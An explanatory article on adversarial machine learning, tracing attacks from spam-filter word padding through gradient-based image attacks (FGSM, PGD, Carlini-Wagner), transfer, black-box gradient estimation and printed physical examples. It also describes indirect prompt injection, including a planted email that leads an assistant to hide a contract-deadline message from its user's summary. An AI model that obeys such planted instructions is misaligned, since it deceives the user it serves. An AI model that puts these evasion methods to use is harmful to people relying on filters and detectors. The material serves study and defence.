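# Adversarial inputs that change what AI models say or decide without people noticing

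## What an unnoticed adversarial input is

An adversarial input is a picture, sound, text or document that someone has crafted to make an AI model give an output that the attacker wants and that an honest reading of the input would not give. In a standard example from MIT lecture notes, an image-recognition model labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner because of added noise too faint for the eye to see. An older example is a spam email padded with harmless words until the filter lets it pass. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

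Many adversarial inputs look odd enough that a person who saw one would question it. If an input goes unnoticed, nobody corrects the model. This matters more now that people use models for more than labelling. Anyone can check a label against the photograph, but someone who has an assistant sort their email or tell them whether a news picture is genuine may read only the assistant's answer.

Researchers disagree on how broadly to define an adversarial input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broad definition, which covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the work it surveyed used a narrower definition, in which the attacker makes a small change, called a perturbation, to an ordinary input that the model handles correctly. The broad definition fits today's attacks better, because a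 web page written from scratch to mislead an assistant has no original to compare it with.

### From input to answer

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list. To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so even a tiny colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels comes to 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifiers multiply each number by a weight, add up the results together with a constant, and so reach a score for every label. The highest score wins. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) work this through for a toy picture of four grey pixels:

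| Label | Weight for pixel 1 (value 56) | Pixel 2 (231) | Pixel 3 (24) | Pixel 4 (2) | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |

This classifier outputs "dog". A neural network chains many such steps and may have billions of weights, but one that classifies still ends in a row of scores.

Training sets the weights using a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is. A common loss function turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. In an example from Adam Mickiewicz University, a model gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.13 for "cat" and 0.87 for "car", so the loss is 2.04. If the model had given "cat" 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01. Training lowers the loss over many labelled examples by using the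 gradient to decide how to change the weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises or falls when that weight changes a little.

An attacker can use the same calculation while leaving the weights alone. He computes the slope for every number in the input, which shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to increase the error. In the toy picture, darkening the first three pixels and brightening the fourth all favour "cat" over "dog". Changing each pixel by eight steps closes 56.8 points of a 534.7-point gap, far too little to change the answer. But a photograph has many thousands of values, and the small gains add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that, for this reason, even a simple linear classifier can have adversarial inputs if the input has enough values.

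A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any email or web page the assistant has fetched all arrive in one stream of tokens. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many of these systems' weaknesses to this design. Because data and instructions share one channel, a sentence in an email can work as a command.

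A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, write its operation as one line, which in simpler letters reads

answer = D( T(p) ⊕ I(x) ).

The text encoder T turns the prompt p into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for prompts with similar meanings. The image encoder I does the same for the picture x. The sign ⊕ means that the two lists are joined, and the decoder D, a language model, produces the answer from the result. In this design the decoder receives only the picture's embedding, not the picture itself. If an attacker can shift the embedding of one man's portrait towards that of another man's, the decoder answers as if the picture showed the other man, however little the portrait has changed.

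### Attacker, model and observer

An unnoticed attack has to fool the model without a person noticing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes such attacks in terms of three parties. The model is a vision-language model in public use. The attacker controls the image given to the model and sometimes also the question. The observer is whoever is meant to accept the result, most often the user who reads the answer.

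An unnoticed adversarial input must meet two conditions. The first, the behavioural goal, is that the model's response serves the attacker's purpose, for instance by spreading a false story or recommending a poor product. The second, the observer constraint, is that the observer cannot distinguish the conversation, including both input and output, from a reference the attacker has chosen, usually an ordinary exchange. A doctored picture that changes the model's answer as intended but looks doctored fails the observer constraint, while one that looks clean but leaves the answer unchanged is not an attack because it fails the behavioural goal.

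How strict the second condition is depends on who is looking. Suppose a seller alters a product photograph so that an AI shopping agent will recommend the product. The observer is an auditor, human or automated, who may inspect the photograph weeks later. The photograph only has to look like a routine submission, so that the seller can deny having tampered with it.

To find the limits of such attacks, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker, the "perception oracle", who can show people one picture and give the model another. The model answers honestly about the picture it receives. If a user asks "who died today?", no picture will make an honest model with access to the news name a living person. But an attacker who also writes the question can mislead people about who died. He shows them a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, gives the model a portrait of a living one, and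 asks "who is it?" The model correctly names the man in the portrait, and readers think he is the one who died.

The two conditions apply to sound, text and documents as well as pictures, though the mechanism may differ. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in outside content, such as a web page, that a model reads while working for a user. The model reads the content accurately but follows the attacker's instructions. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their own attack from prompt injection for this reason, though the difference matters little to a user who has noticed nothing.

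### How an input escapes notice

Some adversarial changes are too small to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes pairs of inputs that look identical to people but get different outputs. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change an indistinguishable perturbation. Under this requirement, the strictest in their scheme, the attacker must work from whatever picture they are given, and a person who compares the two versions must find no difference. Whether people find one depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look.

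In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service that an attacker could harm only with a change of this kind, and found no compelling case. Subtlety would often help attackers, but they could manage without it. Zhang and colleagues now offer the trusted assistant as such a case, because only a visible change would alert its user that the answer concerns a different picture. The argument is good, but it shows only that the picture must arouse no suspicion, which is easier to achieve than strict indistinguishability. They concede that their own alterations are not fully imperceptible, especially at high resolution, and someone who sees a photograph on social media rarely has the original to compare it with.

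That easier standard also covers changes that people can see but find unremarkable. Gilmer and colleagues call an input non-suspicious if people take it for real, whatever it contains. In one of their scenarios, banned visitors try to get past face-recognition cameras while guards patrol the area. The guards check that every face is uncovered but do not know the banned faces, so any disguise that looks like an ordinary face will get past them. In another, a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds innocent triggers a command in a voice assistant. Stickers on a road sign also qualify, because drivers see them without suspecting anything.

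In other cases the person never sees the content. Assistants and agents (models that act through tools such as a mailbox or a browser) read emails, files and web pages on the user's behalf. Attackers can put instructions in parts of a page or file that don't appear on screen, a technique NIST lists as injection hiding. Often they don't need to hide the instructions, because someone who asks for a summary of fifty emails wants to avoid opening them and so won't see even plainly visible text.

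The answer may also show no sign of the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, call this concealment. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a planted marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues judge such logs too long and complex for people to check in practice. They therefore use a covert success rate, which counts only the attacks that leave no trace in the answer.

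Pictures can have the same effect. In the 2025 work on self-interpreting images, Zhang and colleagues altered a chart of a falling share price and asked a model how the fall might affect investors' confidence. The model's answer discussed the fall and was ordinary except that it presented the fall as a chance to buy.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A targeted attack seeks one chosen output, such as the label "dog" for a picture of a cat. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, which in this case is any label other than "cat". Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted success, so an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants) means little unless the tester says which kind was counted.

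The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. NIST also recognises grey-box cases, such as an attacker who knows how a model is built but lacks its weights. Testers run white-box tests to learn how a system performs in the worst case, against an unusually well-informed attacker.

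Keeping a model's weights secret gives it limited protection. An attacker can compute a perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights anyone can download, and then try the resulting input on the secret model. Such inputs often work on both models, which researchers call transfer. Zhang and colleagues used public image encoders as surrogates to attack commercial assistants.

The attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any one value. Digital pictures commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so budgets come in steps of 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8, or about 3% of its range, so a red value of 120 could end anywhere from 112 to 128. A budget of 32/255 would let the same value end anywhere from 88 to 152, and a change that large is much easier to see.

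The budget applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every pixel. Mathematicians call this measure, the largest change to any one value, the L∞ norm. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes it alongside two others: L0, which counts the pixels that have changed, and L2, the straight-line distance between the two pictures' lists of numbers. L∞ and L2 can rank the same two changes in opposite order. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moving all 150,528 values by 8 steps gives an L∞ distance of 8 and an L2 distance of about 3,104. Turning a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both.

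None of these numbers measures what people see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, but for most pictures it counts as a large change by any such norm. Two altered pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different, one almost untouched and the other plainly damaged. If the budget is small, an observer will probably notice nothing, but only a test with people can establish that.

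### Jailbreaks and poisoned training data

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections differ from unnoticed adversarial inputs in who is deceived and when. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. NIST classes it as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the main user of the system. He knows what he typed and wants the output, so there is no user to deceive and the output need not look natural. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and often harms the user.

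Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker adds or alters training examples or tampers with the model itself. This damages the weights before anyone uses the model. An adversarial input doesn't change the weights, but exploits a weakness left by ordinary training. A backdoor combines the two methods. The attacker plants a weakness by training the model to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture, and later supplies an input that contains the trigger.

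Many assistants look up documents in a database and add them to the model's input before it answers. When an attacker slips a document into that database, researchers call it "knowledge base poisoning." Despite the name, the technique belongs with adversarial inputs because it involves no training, and NIST treats it as a form of indirect prompt injection.

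## 2004 to 2017: from spam filters to gradient attacks on images

Research on adversarial inputs began with spam. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), dates the first papers to 2004. Many other accounts start about ten years later, with image-recognition networks. Biggio and Roli object that image researchers spent those later years rediscovering things that spam and malware researchers already knew.

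### Innocent words in spam

The standard spam filter of the early 2000s was a naive Bayes classifier. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as the word's weight. A word that occurs in 2% of spam and 8% of legitimate messages gets log(2/8), or about −1.4. The filter adds the weights of the words in a message to a constant and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. This is the same kind of weighted sum that labels the toy picture of a dog. A spammer can keep his sales pitch and add words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold.

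To get past a Bayesian filter by adding innocent words, a spammer first has to know which words work. Paul Graham, an early champion of these filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not find out, because the most innocent words (the names of one's friends, the terms of one's work) differ from one recipient to the next. John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile spam-filter project tested this for a 2004 conference at MIT. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recounts that he first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that alerts the sender when it loads, and used a second Bayesian filter to learn from these alerts which words had helped. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam delivered. He judged the attack impractical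 because a mail program that blocks remote images cuts off the feedback.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. Each change to a message costs the spammer something, and each delivered message earns him a fixed amount. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the message's spam score below the filter's threshold, and leaves the message alone if those changes cost more than he would earn. If he can only add words, and every word costs the same, he adds them in order of innocence, starting with the most innocent.

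Dalvi and colleagues tested attacks on a spam filter using the archive of a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when he could only swap words for synonyms. They also built a filter that allows for the chance that an innocent-looking message is disguised spam, and it missed only 93 under the word-adding attack. But this result assumed that the spammer kept attacking the old filter. When both sides kept adapting, the filter's performance in one version of the game rose and fell without settling. Words that spammers overused stopped looking innocent, so spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful to spammers again.

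This game assumes that the spammer knows the filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and measured what a spammer could do without knowing the weights. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters compute a weighted sum, but maximum entropy training tunes the weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail.

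To find words that help spam get through, a spammer with no access to the filter can compare word frequencies in public texts, such as news articles, with those in a public archive of spam. A spammer with a mailbox behind the filter can do better. He takes a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time, sending each version to himself, until the filter blocks it. That last version is just over the threshold for spam, so he can use it to test other words. If adding a word gets the message through, the word is a good one. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam delivered.

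| Attack | Naive Bayes: words added | Test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public word lists only | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but an attacker could defeat it with nine words because it gave a few words very large weights. The best-words attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for one filter and 99.9% for the other. Retraining on the padded messages restored both filters to about their old level. Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective, and it works as long as the filter's owner retrains faster than spammers find new words.

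In all this work, it didn't matter if the recipient noticed the padding, as long as they could still read the pitch. Lowd and Meek pointed out that a spammer could make the padding look natural by copying paragraphs from the internet that contained many of the right words. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers also began putting their text into images in 2005, and when filter makers responded with software that reads text in images, spammers covered the images with random noise.

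### Following the slope past a malware detector

In a weighted sum, each input has the same effect regardless of the other inputs, so an attacker only needs to find the largest weights. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, in which the inputs interact, would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of the files past a nonlinear version. They suspected that the nonlinear version's calculation was too hard to invert.

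An attacker doesn't have to invert it, because the gradient already shows which changes lower the score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper whose public online copy dates from 2017, state the attacker's task as

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

Here g is the detector's score, which is positive for files it classifies as malicious, x₀ is the original file, and d_max is the largest total change allowed. The attack computes the gradient of g at the current file and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the total change now exceeds d_max, the attack moves the file back to the edge of the permitted region (projection). It repeats these steps until the score stops falling.

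The detector in their experiment counted keywords that describe a PDF file's internal structure. Deleting such a keyword can break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. A nonlinear detector of the type that had seemed safe took more additions, but it could also be evaded.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score was almost flat for most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack's objective that pulls the file towards known harmless ones. This gave the attack a direction to follow where the score was flat, and it got past the networks far more often. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey, credits this work with the first proof that nonlinear malware detectors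 are vulnerable to such attacks.

The same paper includes an early demonstration on images, in which a linear classifier mistakes an altered handwritten 3 for a 7. Biggio and colleagues did not ask whether a person would notice the alteration. They were interested in detectors that run without anyone looking.

### The ostrich pictures

Christian Szegedy and his colleagues were studying what image-recognition networks learn, not how to attack them. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the search to alter the background or the shape of the object. Instead, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

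Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, start from a picture x with values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l. They want the smallest perturbation r for which the network labels x + r as l, with all values still between 0 and 1. An optimiser can't follow a slope towards this goal, because a label either changes or doesn't. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with the loss function, which changes smoothly:

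minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l).

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second falls as the network gives label l a higher probability. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the label does not change, and if it is too small, the perturbation is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to solve the problem for a series of values of c and find a small perturbation that still produced label l.

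"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that, for every picture and every network tested, a barely visible change could make the network mislabel the picture. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled one set of pictures correctly before they were altered and labelled them all "ostrich" afterwards. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps of a colour value.

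Random noise of that size has almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations about one-sixteenth as large, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Nearly every picture that a network labelled correctly seemed to have an almost identical one that it labelled wrongly. This was surprising because researchers had assumed that a network that labels new pictures correctly would give the same label to two almost identical pictures. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the wrongly labelled inputs lie in pockets so small that ordinary pictures almost never fall into one, but so numerous that there is one close to every picture. They compared them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close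 to every point on it. They also said that they had no deep understanding of how often these inputs occur.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simpler explanation a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that neural networks, despite their layers, behave so much like weighted sums that small changes add up in them too. Later research has proposed other causes, but the arithmetic behind this one is sound and explains why random noise doesn't have the same effect.

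Take a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and a linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.1, some positive and some negative. The budget is 2/255, or about 0.0078 on the scale from 0 to 1. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.0078, or 0.00078, to the score. All 3,072 changes push the same way, so the score rises by

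3,072 × 0.1 × 2/255 ≈ 2.4.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down by the same 2/255. Each change still moves the score by 0.00078, but about half of the changes move it up and half move it down, and they mostly cancel. What remains is the typical distance from zero after 3,072 random steps. Since the variances of independent steps add up, this distance grows with the square root of the number of steps:

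√3,072 × 0.1 × 2/255 ≈ 0.04.

The crafted change is about 55 times as strong as the random one, because 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072, the number of inputs. In general, if a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input can change by at most ε, an attacker can shift the output by εmn, while random noise shifts it by roughly εm√n. The attacker's advantage is therefore about √n, or about 388 for a 224-by-224-pixel color image, which has 150,528 values.

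A shift of 2.4 is large for a classifier that turns its scores into probabilities. If the classifier has two labels and gives the right one a probability of 80%, the attack lowers that to about 26%. The random noise typically moves it by less than one percentage point.

For a neural network the attacker has no fixed weights to read off, but he can use the gradient in their place. Write J for the loss and g₁ to gₙ for its slopes with respect to the n values of the picture. For small changes η₁ to ηₙ,

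J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Each change may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. Because every term contains only one of the changes, the attacker can choose them one at a time. He sets ηᵢ to ε where the slope is positive and to −ε where it is negative. In one line,

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the right label and ∇ₓJ for the list of slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, where L-BFGS needs many, and this made it cheap enough to train networks on their own adversarial inputs, a defence known as adversarial training. To aim for a chosen label, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the signs.

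The best-known picture in the field comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labels a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The attack changes every pixel value by 0.007 on the network's scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The result looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The perturbation alone, when magnified, looks like coloured static and does not resemble a gibbon.

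The method also did well over whole test sets. A simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a stronger network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. These tests used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and his co-authors justified this by saying that people can read such digits without difficulty, which is true and shows that the right answer stayed the same. But a person could still easily see that the picture had been altered, so the panda is much better evidence for an unnoticed attack than the digits.

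### Many small steps

The fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient at the original image and then changes the image in a single step. For a linear model, this is the best possible attack. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a pixel that the attacker should brighten at first may need darkening later.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore replaced the jump with several smaller steps, which worked better, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) puts the method in its general form, projected gradient descent:

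xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

L is the loss, xᵗ is the picture after t steps, and α is the size of a step. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the slopes of the loss for the picture as it now is.
2. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back every value that has moved more than ε from the original.

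Suppose a red value starts at 120, the budget ε is 8 and the step size α is 2. If the slope stays positive, the value reaches 128 after four rounds. The fifth round would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the slope turns negative after two rounds, the value reaches only 124 before it starts to fall. The fast gradient sign method is the special case with a single step of size ε, so it would have moved the value straight to 128.

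Both methods try to make the loss as large as possible within a fixed budget, but the improved method searches more effectively. Biggio and Roli note that the improved method was another rediscovery, since the 2013 attack on PDF detectors already combined gradient steps with a projection.

They also prefer to test security with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, rather than by finding the smallest one that works. An attacker has no reason to stop as soon as the label changes, and will use the whole limit to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. A tester should therefore raise the limit in stages and plot how accuracy falls, because the classifier that does best on clean pictures may do worst under attack. In one such test on a humanoid robot's vision system, a simple defence that rejects unusual inputs helped only against small perturbations. With larger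 ones, the system's internal representation of a bottle of laundry detergent became indistinguishable from that of a cup, though the picture still looked nothing like a cup.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Szegedy had asked how little a picture has to change to fool a model, and the answer remained a useful measure of how fragile the model is. But a weak attack can miss small changes that would work, which makes the model look robust. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner returned to the question with a much stronger search. They were responding to a defence called defensive distillation, which had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

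Their attack looks for a perturbation δ and a target label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with all values of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The first term is the size of the perturbation, in whichever of the three usual measures the tester has chosen. The difference from the 2013 attack is mainly in f. Szegedy and colleagues used the loss, which depends on the network's probabilities. Carlini and Wagner used the scores before the network turns them into probabilities, written Z:

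f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

f is the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score. For the toy picture that scores 437.9 for "dog" and −96.8 for "cat", with "cat" as the target, f starts at 534.7 and falls to zero when the two scores are equal. If κ is zero, f goes no lower, and the optimiser then only has to make the perturbation smaller. With a larger κ, the target must lead by that margin, which makes the wrong answer more confident but requires a larger perturbation.

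Distillation pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the loss becomes almost flat, which left the earlier attacks with no slope to follow. Biggio's first attack on neural networks had stalled for much the same reason. Working with raw scores avoided this problem because they still have usable slopes.

To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which can't leave that range, and lets the optimiser change w freely. It repeats the whole search with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that reaches the target.

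The attack also handles each measure of size differently. L2, the straight-line distance, fits the formula directly. L∞ counts only the largest change, which gives the optimiser no guidance about the others, so the attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. For L0, the number of altered pixels, it runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring the pixels whose changes contributed least and leaving them fixed from then on.

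Carlini and Wagner's attacks produced the target label on 100% of the pictures they tried, for both distilled and ordinary networks. On ordinary networks, their perturbations were never larger than those of earlier attacks and were often much smaller. They even fooled Inception v3, a network for large photographs, into changing a picture's label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

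They were also stricter than most about what counts as success. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, and it takes a smaller change to make a model label a cat as a dog than as an aeroplane. They reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target, because reporting only the easiest can make an attack look much stronger than it is.

### One pattern for many pictures

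All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single pattern, almost invisible to the eye, can make a network mislabel most of the natural images it is added to.

The goal is a pattern v, no larger than a set budget, for which

label(x + v) ≠ label(x)

holds for a chosen share of all pictures x. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes how the search works. It goes through a collection of training pictures one by one. When the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the search finds a small extra push that takes the picture over the nearest boundary between labels and adds this push to the pattern. If the pattern has become too large, a projection shrinks it to the budget. The search passes over the collection until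 the pattern works on enough of the pictures. With only 2,000 training pictures it gave patterns that changed about half of the labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the boundaries around different pictures have a shared geometry, so that a few directions lead out of the right label from almost anywhere. An attacker can therefore prepare one pattern and add it to pictures he hasn't seen yet. The patterns also worked well on networks other than the one used to compute them. But the attack was untargeted, so the attacker couldn't choose which wrong label the network gave.

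### Attacking a model whose weights are secret

An attacker who can't see inside a model can train a substitute, called a surrogate, and compute the attack on that. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate detector on only 100 files, labeled with the target detector's outputs. Attacks computed on the surrogate worked almost as well against the target as attacks computed on the target itself.

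Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between image networks in more detail. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different numbers of units, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layout as A, on the second. They then crafted inputs to fool A and tested them on all three networks. The table shows the share of these inputs that each network misclassified. The size of a change is its typical amount per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

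| Change to the digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted against A, size about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Crafted against A, enlarged to size 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbation that fools A has little effect on C. When enlarged, it fools C on 43% of the digits, while noise of the same size causes almost no errors. An attacker can therefore compensate for not knowing a model's weights by making a larger change, but larger changes are easier to see.

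Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed transfer to the same near-linear behaviour. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that fools one tends to fool another. How often this works still depends on the surrogate, the network the inputs are crafted against. In their test, inputs crafted against an adversarially trained version of a network fooled the ordinary version 40.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% in the other direction.

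Carlini and Wagner used the margin κ to improve transfer. An input that fools the surrogate by only a small margin may not fool a slightly different model. They computed high-confidence inputs, with a large margin, on an ordinary network and found that these also fooled a distilled one.

These transfer rates count any wrong answer as a success, and targeted attacks were harder to transfer. An untargeted attack only has to push the picture out of the region where the model gives the right label. Models that perform well agree closely on where that region is because they all learned it from similar data. A targeted attack has to push the picture into the region of one particular wrong label, out of 999 on ImageNet, and nothing in training makes two models agree on which wrong label lies in which direction. A step that changes the surrogate's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon" may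 change the target's label to some other animal.

Attackers responded by using several surrogates at once. With K models, the objective for a target label t becomes

minimise loss₁(x′, t) + loss₂(x′, t) + … + loss_K(x′, t), within the budget.

A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one model lowers only one of these terms, so to lower all of them it has to exploit a weakness the models share. A model outside the group is then more likely to have that weakness too. Attacks on the commercial assistants of 2026 still use public models in this way.

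The other approach is to learn from the secret model's own answers. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, the companion to their spam study, named the general problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker tries to learn just enough about an unknown classifier to get past it. One option is to use the answers to train a surrogate, as in the PDF experiment. Another is to estimate the gradient directly. If the system returns a probability with each label, the attacker can compute the loss L himself. He raises one value of the picture by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

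slope ≈ ( L(value + h) − L(value − h) ) / 2h.

This takes two queries for each value, or 6,144 for a single gradient of a 32-by-32-pixel image and 301,056 for a 224-by-224 one. An attack needs many gradients, so the number of queries quickly becomes impractical. The attacker can use fewer queries by changing all the values at once in a random pattern and measuring how the loss changes. Each pattern gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and the average over many patterns approaches the true gradient.

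When a system returns only a label, the attacker can search for a picture on the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change switches the answer, and probe from there. Lowd and Meek's spammer did the same with a message that the filter only just blocked. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 mailboxes.

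## From 2016: printed objects, road signs and sound

In the image attacks described so far, the attacker gives the model a file, so the model receives the exact pixel values he chose. When he alters a sign or a recording that the model receives through a camera or microphone, the viewing angle, light, distance and sensor noise also affect the values that reach the model. A perturbation that depends on exact values may no longer work.

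### Photographs of printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how many adversarial inputs still work after being printed and photographed. They computed the inputs for the image network Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the same network. They took the photographs by hand in normal indoor light, pointing the phone roughly straight at the page, and did not adjust the perturbations to allow for the camera.

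The table shows how often the network still gave the right label under two of their attacks, using 102 randomly chosen pictures for each row. One attack is the fast gradient sign method. The other takes many small steps towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability.

| Attack and budget | Altered pictures, as files | Altered pictures, photographed | Unaltered pictures, photographed |
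|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| One step, 4/255 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Many steps, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Many steps, 4/255 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

Although the many-step attack was far stronger on files, it was far weaker on paper. At 4/255, printing and photographing the pictures removed almost all of its effect. Kurakin and his co-authors think that many small steps produce a subtler pattern, which the camera destroys more easily. At 16/255, even among the pictures that the attack had made the network mislabel most confidently, the network labelled 87.5% correctly again after they were printed and photographed. In separate tests, changes in brightness and contrast weakened the attacks only a little, while blur, noise and JPEG compression weakened them much more.

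Kurakin and colleagues judged that people would see changes within a budget of 16/255 as slight noise, if they noticed them at all. A passer-by would therefore see an ordinary printed photograph. Some of the prints also fooled a phone demo app that ran a different network, but according to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the method seems to work only when the page is directly in front of the camera.

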